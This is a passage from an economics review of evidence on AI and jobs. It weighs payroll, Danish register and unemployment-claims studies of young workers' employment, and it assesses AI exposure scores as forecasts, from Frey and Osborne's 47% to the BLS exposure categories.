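Their pay results are harder to explain by a general slump. Before December 2022, graduates whose first jobs were more exposed had higher salaries. Afterwards, this advantage was about 70% smaller. By contrast, Frank and colleagues found from college syllabuses that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills had slightly shorter job searches after ChatGPT. Neither finding is strong evidence, because the salaries are estimates from a commercial model and the association with job searches is only 0.024 standard deviations of search time for each standard deviation of exposed coursework.

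In the payroll data, the decline also began before ChatGPT's release. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office jobs survived the pandemic better. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Around 13 points of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, returning it to roughly its 2018–19 level, and around 17 came after. The decline averaged about five points a year in both periods, with no sign that it sped up after the release.

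Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a reversal of the pandemic boom should have stopped once employment returned to its old level. Instead, the decline continued for more than three years. Frank and colleagues' evidence on when the decline began is convincing, but an early start doesn't rule out AI as a reason it continued. The original cause may have faded as AI began to reduce employment, or a single cause unrelated to AI may have caused the whole decline.

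### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The leading rival explanation is interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began to raise them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage firms from investing and hiring. Frank and colleagues tested this by allowing unemployment risk in exposed occupations to respond differently to the interest rate. Exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but once they allowed for this difference, the effect was statistically insignificant and explained almost none of the variation in risk.

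In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue that interest rates affect employment overall but are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. They used other economists' estimates of how each occupation responded to interest rates before 2020. By these estimates, exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others, since construction is very sensitive and barely exposed. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the main estimate in the table above almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked.

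The two teams therefore disagree about whether exposed jobs are especially sensitive to interest rates, and both have weak evidence. Frank and colleagues estimate the sensitivity partly from the disputed period, when rates, the end of the pandemic boom and the spread of AI overlapped, so their estimate could include the effects of all three. The older estimates avoid that problem but mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how higher rates affected software firms and consultancies in 2022. The continued widening of the gap is a better argument against the interest-rate explanation, although firms can take years to resume hiring.

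Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. In the same year, a tax change forced American firms to spread the cost of developing software over several years instead of deducting it at once. The over-hiring and the tax change would both have hurt programmers, who are among the most exposed workers. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computing occupations, the estimate for young workers hardly changed, and removing technology firms reduced it only slightly. Over-hiring in technology therefore can't explain the whole gap, though it may explain why programmers struggled. Banks and consultancies may also have hired too many people, which these exclusions don't test.

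Remote work is a more serious possibility, because beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, and many exposed jobs can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could in the payroll data and found that exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. Lambert and Schindler defined beginners by the seniority of the job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the worker's age.

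### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Since exposure scores don't show which employers use AI, a more direct test is to compare adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations including customer support, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

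Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. But they already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the gap in 2024 alone is not evidence that AI raised their pay. After adjusting for earlier differences and trends, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or said they saved more than an hour a day, earned no more as a result.

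Jobs for young people in several of these occupations declined in Denmark, as they did in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their share of early-career workers more than other workplaces. The estimates rule out an additional fall of more than about a third of a percentage point. Around 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so encouragement could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The overall share fell by about 0.6 points, from roughly 8%, so encouragement by employers could account for less than a quarter of the fall.

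This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause of the early decline, but the comparison has limits. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to support their use, which makes the two kinds of workplace more alike. Employers that had not adopted AI might also have stopped recruiting in anticipation of it, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge. If they did so as much as adopters, the comparison would not detect AI's effect on hiring.

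They also looked for effects that spread from adopters to everyone else. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of people who did not use chatbots said that AI had not affected their pay. These checks make large hidden effects on pay unlikely, though people who were never hired could not have reported one.

The only outcome that changed was movement between occupations. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. Those who switched occupation saw their earnings grow 12 points more than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped them move into better jobs, but people who have just started an unfamiliar job also have more reason to use a chatbot.

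American evidence on adoption is mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms that advertised for generative-AI specialists began to employ relatively fewer junior staff in 2023. Such advertisements are an imperfect sign of adoption, because a firm can give its staff a chatbot without hiring a specialist. Frank and colleagues report that Liu and Webber, writing for the Federal Reserve, found no reduction in hiring where AI adoption was highest. A survey-based study by Hartley and colleagues found small wage gains and no fall in job openings or employment in exposed occupations.

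Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell which firms in the payroll data had adopted AI, because ADP had removed the firms' names, so they compared states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most for their size, and fell least in the states that use it least. The pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with a lot of Claude use also tend to have more technology firms.

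### The missing white-collar jobs

None of these comparisons can count jobs lost across the economy. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit group, tried to count them by extending the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). On that trend, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

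The report gives the same explanation as the payroll study, that employers have hired fewer people rather than laid workers off. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier paper by Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extended the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year and found white-collar sectors about 3 million jobs, or 8%, short, twice the later estimate. For example, 30 million jobs would grow over seven years to 32.2 million at 1% a year or 34.2 million at 1.9%, so the choice of rate alone changes the estimated shortfall by 2 million.

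Projecting the trend forward also assumes that nothing but AI could have changed it. The institute and RAISE US say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the shortfall. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar sectors had fallen by 1.9% since its peak in November 2022, while their output kept growing. Weak demand alone would normally reduce output too. But firms that had hired too many people could also produce more with fewer of them, so rising output per worker doesn't show that AI caused the decline.

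### Why the studies reach different results

Several studies of all workers have found little change. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers with high observed exposure, and only tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. An August 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, used five exposure measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as evidence that there has been no widespread decline in exposed jobs, which agrees with the payroll results for all ages.

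| Study | Measure of exposure or use | Data | Workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Eloundou scores | US payrolls, to June 2026 | Aged 22–25 | Employment 19% below that of less exposed peers |
| The same study | Eloundou scores | US payrolls, to June 2026 | Older workers | No comparable gap |
| The same study | Eloundou scores | US household survey, 2022–24 | Youngest workers | Gap of 2.2 points, not significant |
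| Frank and colleagues | Eloundou scores | US unemployment claims, to October 2025 | All who can claim | Risk rose from early 2022, then levelled off |
| The same study | Eloundou scores | LinkedIn profiles, to December 2024 | New graduates | Fewer entered exposed jobs, from before ChatGPT |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Observed exposure | US household survey | All workers | No systematic rise in unemployment |
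| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Five exposure measures | US workers, to 2025 | All workers | No widespread decline |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot use and employers' policies | Danish survey and registers, to December 2024 | 11 exposed occupations | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | None; past trend | US white-collar employment, to 2026 | All ages | 1.5 million jobs below trend |

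The choice of exposure score explains less of the disagreement than one might expect, although scores from different rating models can change some estimates a great deal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the payroll analysis with five other measures, including the Felten index and Microsoft's applicability score, and found with each that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. Frank and colleagues also found the early rise in unemployment risk with other scores. The two teams reach different conclusions from the same Eloundou ratings, so the ratings can't explain the difference. The choice of measure matters more for studying the mechanism, because only usage records distinguish automated from augmentative use.

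The choice of outcome explains much more of the difference between studies' findings. A fall in hiring reduces the number of young employees in payroll records without adding to unemployment claims or changing the pay of existing staff. Averaging over all ages also dilutes any effect confined to a small group.

The results also depend on the period studied. In the payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points from 2022 to 2024 and about 20.5 points by mid-2026. The Danish records, the LinkedIn data and the comparison with the household survey all end in 2024, before much of the recent widening and before AI agents could do long pieces of work unaided. The start date matters too, because a study that begins in November 2022 misses the decline that was already under way and treats all later changes as possibly due to AI.

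The remaining difference between the studies is the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so their results still include the effects of interest rates, remote work and the graduate job market. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces within the same occupations, which removes most of those effects but also removes any hiring freeze common to workplaces that adopted AI and those that didn't. The Burning Glass Institute compares white-collar employment with earlier white-collar employment, so its results include the effects of every change since 2019.

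A Danish study links chatbot use to official employment records. Extending it beyond December 2024 would show whether early-career hiring has since fallen more at workplaces that adopted AI. Frank and colleagues call for similar data in the United States that connect workers, their employers and the employers' actual use of AI.

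## Exposure scores as forecasts

Most evidence compares exposure scores with past changes in pay or employment. An agency that funds retraining needs to know which occupations will shrink over the next five years, and a score that fits the last decade well may not help predict that.

### What a fair test requires

To test an exposure score as a forecast, researchers need to fix the score in advance, choose an observed outcome such as employment and a date on which to measure it, and set a simple baseline to beat. They also have to state beforehand how exposure translates into the outcome, because a score of 0.6 doesn't imply any particular loss of jobs. This requires assumptions about adoption. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, exposure measures assess whether automating a task is feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely automation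 is and how fast it happens.

The obvious baseline is past growth, since shrinking occupations often keep shrinking. If Gan's execution score had been published in 2022 as a forecast of AI's effects, it would have seemed correct, but execution-heavy white-collar occupations had already been lagging for a decade.

A common way to compare a forecast with a baseline is a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_o (g_o - \hat{g}_o)^2}{\sum_o (g_o - b_o)^2}$$

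Here $g_o$ is the actual growth of occupation $o$, $\hat{g}_o$ is the growth forecast from its exposure and $b_o$ is the baseline forecast. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one only as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0. The table gives an invented example, with growth in per cent over five years.

| Occupation | Past growth (baseline) | Forecast from exposure | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
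| Data entry keyers | −6 | −9 | −7 |
| Nurses | +8 | +4 | +6 |
| Roofers | +3 | +6 | +4 |

The exposure forecast has the right sign for all three occupations but is less accurate overall than the baseline, which ignores AI and extends the old trends. The forecast's squared errors add up to 12 and the baseline's to 6, so the forecast's skill is 1 − 12/6, or −1.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In the best-known result in this field, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk of computerisation. The study covered 702 occupations, but Frey and Osborne directly labelled only 70 of them, giving each a 1 if they thought it automatable and a 0 if not. They did this with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford. According to slides from Technequality, a European research project, they labelled only the occupations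 they felt most confident about.

They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET ratings of abilities that machines lacked at the time, in perception and manipulation, creativity and social intelligence. A Gaussian process classifier learned how the ratings related to the 70 labels and gave each of the 702 occupations a probability. In its usual form, such a classifier estimates

$$p_o = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x_o)}}$$

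where $x_o$ is the list of nine ratings and $f$ is a flexible function that takes similar values for occupations with similar ratings. A value of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a value of 0.85 gives 0.70. The result measures how confidently the classifier groups an occupation with those that the researchers had called automatable. It isn't the share of jobs that will disappear.

Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 0.7, and the 47% is the share of workers in those occupations. Because of the cut-off, a small change in one probability can change this share a lot. Suppose three occupations of equal size have probabilities of 0.95, 0.71 and 0.10. Two are above the cut-off, so 67% of workers are at high risk. If the middle probability falls to 0.69, the share drops to 33%, although the average probability barely changes.

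Osborne describes a test of the classifier in which the 70 labelled occupations were randomly split in half 100 times. Such a test shows whether the classifier can reproduce the researchers' judgements for occupations it was not trained on, but not whether those judgements were right, because none of the labels records a job that a machine had taken over.

Frey and Osborne made "no attempt to estimate the number of jobs that will actually be automated" and did not specify the number of years. Later readers often took the 47% as a forecast of job losses within 10 to 20 years. Read that way, the forecast period runs until 2033 and is not over yet.

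*Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), by the think tank ITIF, compares Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment growth between 2013 and 2021. Riskier occupations grew more slowly, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the probabilities account for about 7% of the variation in growth. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest probabilities, rose by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%. ITIF also points out that the US economy added 16 million jobs, but that doesn't count against Frey and Osborne, because they didn't forecast total employment.

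The correlation has the expected sign, but it doesn't show that the probabilities improved on a forecast from past growth alone. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland tested both the probabilities and economists' standard approaches against employment changes from 2013 to 2018. They advise against relying on the probabilities and trace the main problems to the subjective labels.

Another study that people cite against the 47% is less relevant because half of the period it covers, 2008 to 2018, came before Frey and Osborne published that estimate. Handel, a sociologist at BLS, examined 11 occupations thought to be at risk, and *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* reports that many of them had grown.

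### Predicting who claims unemployment benefits

Employment can rise in an occupation while many of its workers lose their jobs, if employers replace them with people who have newer skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore tested exposure scores against unemployment claims. They collected monthly counts of people receiving benefits from every US state for 2010 to 2020, by broad occupational group, and defined unemployment risk as

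$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{unemployed}}{\text{unemployed} + \text{employed}}$$

for each group, state and month. If 300 former office workers in a state receive benefits and 9,700 people there have office jobs, the risk is 3%. The correlation between this risk and a group's share of employment was only −0.13, so a score that predicts one of the two outcomes may fail to predict the other.

The table shows how much of the variation in unemployment risk different predictors explained, across about 140,000 observations.

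| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 0.1% |
| Computer use at work | 1.3% |
| Share of workers with a bachelor's degree | 1.8% |
| Arntz and colleagues' automation risk (the best single score) | 10.7% |
| All exposure scores together | 29.8% |
| Baseline of skills, education, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| Baseline and all exposure scores | 75.5% |

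Arntz and colleagues responded to Frey and Osborne with a fuller account of the skills people use at work. They put only 9% of US workers at high risk, according to the 2023 preprint of the unemployment study. Their score explained more of the variation than Frey and Osborne's, but still left almost nine-tenths of it unexplained.

Combining the scores worked much better than using any single score. Frank, Ahn and Moro combined them using LASSO, a form of regression that can drop a predictor by setting its coefficient to zero. Adding the scores to the baseline explained another 18 percentage points of the variation, and they interpret this as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

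They also tested the result out of sample, though not forward in time, using ten-fold cross-validation. In this method, researchers fit a model to nine-tenths of the data, predict the remaining tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every part. This guards against overfitting. But all the tenths came from the same decade, and a model fitted to the claims of Ohio's office workers in February and April 2015 can fairly easily predict their claims in March. A forecasting test would fit the model to data from 2010–2015 and predict 2016–2020.

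The scores weren't fixed in advance either. Frank, Ahn and Moro acknowledge that they applied each score to the whole decade, regardless of when it was published. They included the Eloundou ratings of exposure to language models, which date from 2023, to explain unemployment in data that ended in 2020. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so anything those ratings contributed must reflect some other feature of the occupations. Their coefficient was also negative, meaning that more exposed groups had less unemployment when the other scores were held constant.

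Much of the 18-point gain could come from lasting differences between kinds of work, such as the regular winter lay-offs in construction. The study used 12 fixed scores to describe at most 23 occupational groups, so its model could easily fit such differences. The baseline doesn't include each group's past unemployment risk, which a forecaster would try first. The study is good evidence that no single score predicted unemployment well, but much weaker evidence that a combination could forecast it.

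### Projecting AI's effects from two centuries of patents

Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, make a projection that people could check later. They extended the patent method back to 1850 by having a language model write task lists for the occupations in each US census up to 2010, then comparing the lists with patents from the same period. They found that employment fell when technology affected an occupation's tasks on average, but fell less when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, which matches the pattern described earlier for AI in individual firms. During the twentieth century, technology shifted demand towards occupations with more education, higher pay and more women.

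For AI they project the opposite. The table shows projected differences in annual employment growth over the next decade, in per cent, first using their own assumption about which tasks AI can do and then using the Eloundou ratings.

| Comparison | Their assumption | Eloundou ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated occupations, relative to least educated | −0.65 | −1.21 |
| Managers, relative to middle-wage occupations | −0.59 | −1.05 |
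| Sales and professional, relative to middle-wage | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerical and technical, relative to middle-wage | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| Occupations with most women, relative to fewest | −0.53 | −0.56 |

A difference of 0.65% a year adds up to about 6% in ten years.

The reversal depends on the assumption that AI will replace people in cognitive tasks that need little experience. Schmidt and colleagues treat a cognitive task as fully exposed if it takes less than a year to learn, half exposed if it takes one to five years, and unexposed if it takes longer. They also assume that AI gets about 14% cheaper every year, as computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015, so after ten years it costs less than a quarter of what it does now.

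Schmidt and colleagues' historical data only partly support treating AI as a substitute for cognitive work. From 1910 to 1970, occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology gained employment. The relationship turned negative only in the data from 1960 onwards, when computers spread. Their projection assumes that AI will follow the computer-era pattern. If AI instead helps people with cognitive work, as earlier technology did, the projected relative losses for educated workers could shrink or become gains. They acknowledge this possibility, though they call one version of it highly speculative.

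Economists who discussed the paper raised other objections. Kerr noted that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots, but the projection leaves this out. He said that with robots included, "all bets are off" about which occupations face the greatest threat. He also doubted that anyone can foresee the main uses of a new technology. In the mid-2000s, a forecaster could have guessed that people would use smartphones for payments and navigation, but probably would not have guessed that their largest effect on work would be ride-sharing.

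Tertilt was surprised by the result for women, since nursing, teaching and childcare seem hard to automate. Papanikolaou, one of the paper's four economists, replied that the result comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative jobs. Auclert pointed out that the model covers only relative demand, not total employment. It also leaves out new tasks that AI creates.

Still, the projection gives a direction, a size and a period, which Frey and Osborne's probabilities did not. It is also a more informative test than a forecast that clerical work will keep shrinking, because it contradicts the long-run trend of growth for educated workers.

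### The official exposure categories

BLS was more cautious when it published AI exposure categories alongside its 2025–35 employment projections. It started from five existing measures. Three concern what AI could do: the Felten index, the Eloundou ratings and similar ratings by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who used the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other two are based on Claude and Copilot use.

BLS first converted each measure to percentile ranks, so that an occupation's rank is the share of occupations with lower scores. It then took each occupation's median rank across the three measures of potential and its median rank across the two measures of use. For example, ranks of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 for potential give a median of 0.80, and ranks of 0.95 and 0.70 for use give a median of 0.825. BLS used a clustering program to sort the 831 occupations by these two medians into low, moderate, high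 and very high exposure. It estimated 211 missing ranks, about 5% of the total, from the other measures and the occupational group.

Taking medians limits the influence of one odd measure, but the five measures are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the Eloundou rubric, and the Claude-based measure uses the Eloundou ratings as a filter, so an error in the rubric could affect three of the five.

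BLS warns that an exposure category does not forecast employment, pay or productivity, or estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers. The categories don't distinguish between AI automating work and AI helping workers, and the underlying measures ignore links between tasks. Workers in a "low" exposure occupation are not necessarily safe.

These warnings also apply when people defend exposure scores by showing that they agree with the official projections, as Massenkoff and McCrory did for observed exposure. A projection is also a forecast. If a score and a projection both point to a 5% decline and employment then grows by 3%, both are wrong, and their agreement only makes the error look more credible. They may agree because both extend the same past trend, or because the government economists consulted exposure scores for their projections. The projections for 2025–35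 can't serve as evidence about outcomes until the employment figures for those years are available.

### A measure from share prices

Since so many measures share the same task ratings, one built from different data is useful. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, started from share prices. They obtained records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 language models, covering 380 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from January 2024 to April 2026. From weekly growth in tokens, spending and users they built a single index of AI consumption, and they measured how each company's share price moved with it. In simplified form,

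$$r_{i,t} = a_i + \beta_i F_t + e_{i,t}, \qquad E_o = \sum_i w_{o,i}\,\beta_i$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the return on firm $i$'s shares in week $t$, $F_t$ is the growth of AI consumption, $\beta_i$ is the firm's exposure and $w_{o,i}$ is the share of occupation $o$ employed in that kind of firm. If 70% of an occupation's workers are in firms with a β of 0.4 and 30% in firms with a β of −0.2, the occupation's exposure is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.22.

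Occupations that rely on communication and persuasion had higher exposure on this measure, and those that rely on analysis had lower exposure. Existing exposure scores explained less than 2% of the differences between occupations, so the share-price measure is nearly unrelated to the task ratings. The two measure different things, so this alone doesn't make either of them wrong. A positive β means that a firm's shares tend to rise when people use more AI. Shareholders might gain because AI makes the staff more productive, or because the firm needs fewer of them. Borri and colleagues distinguish their measure from a forecast of displacement.

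The measure is also coarse for occupations. Surgeons and cooks who work only in hospitals would get the same score, because exposure is measured for the employer. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers include many developers. The measure's advantages are that every observation has a date and that its source is investors' money, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a task list. Borri and colleagues tested whether it predicts share returns, and found that firms with high exposure later earned about 0.6 percentage points a week more than firms with low exposure. That result doesn't establish whether the measure predicts employment.

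### Why fixed scores age

The official categories are based on ratings of AI's potential that assume capabilities from mid-2023 at the latest. Lund and colleagues report that leading models have improved by 26% since GPT-4 on an index from the research group Epoch AI, but that percentage doesn't show how many more tasks AI can do.

If AI improved equally at everything, an old score would understate exposure but still rank occupations correctly. Uneven progress is a bigger problem because it can change the ranking. Suppose customer service scored 0.6 and bookkeeping 0.5 in 2023, but by 2026 AI agents had raised those scores to 0.7 and 0.9. A researcher using the 2023 scores would expect a larger effect in customer service, and might conclude that AI had no effect if bookkeeping changed more instead.

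Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built an index of AI exposure that changes over time. They split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had language models from three companies rate each one for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots from March 2023, reasoning models from January 2025 and agents from January 2026. The subtasks stay the same at every stage, so changes in an occupation's score reflect changes in AI's abilities as the models judge them. This let them test whether employment fell where exposure had risen most.

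In the November 2026 version of the study, which uses a national household survey, employment did not fall overall between early 2023 and early 2026. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each 12 points of added exposure, mostly in office and customer service jobs. For three-year periods ending in 2025, the decline was only 3% to 5%. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022, the kind of check on earlier trends that a forecast needs, showed no such pattern. Remote work may account for up to half of the decline.

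This is still an explanation of the past, because the models rated the 2023 chatbots years later, after training on text that probably included news about which jobs AI was affecting. Lund and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study, which used five stages instead of four and covered an earlier period. In that version, 10 points more exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The later version finds no overall fall. Researchers have good reasons to improve an index and add data, but a forecast can't be scored if it changes along with the outcomes.

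In a 2023 preprint, Frank, Ahn and Moro called for researchers to update exposure scores every year. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index for regular updates, so that anyone can compare two editions task by task. Their use of open-weight models helps because nobody could repeat the ratings if a company withdrew a model that ran only on its own servers.

With several dated editions, researchers could publish a forecast of 2029 employment based on the 2026 scores, state the expected loss for each point of exposure, and compare the result with past growth. The 2026 edition would have to stay unchanged, because only scores from before the outcome can be used to test whether it was predicted.
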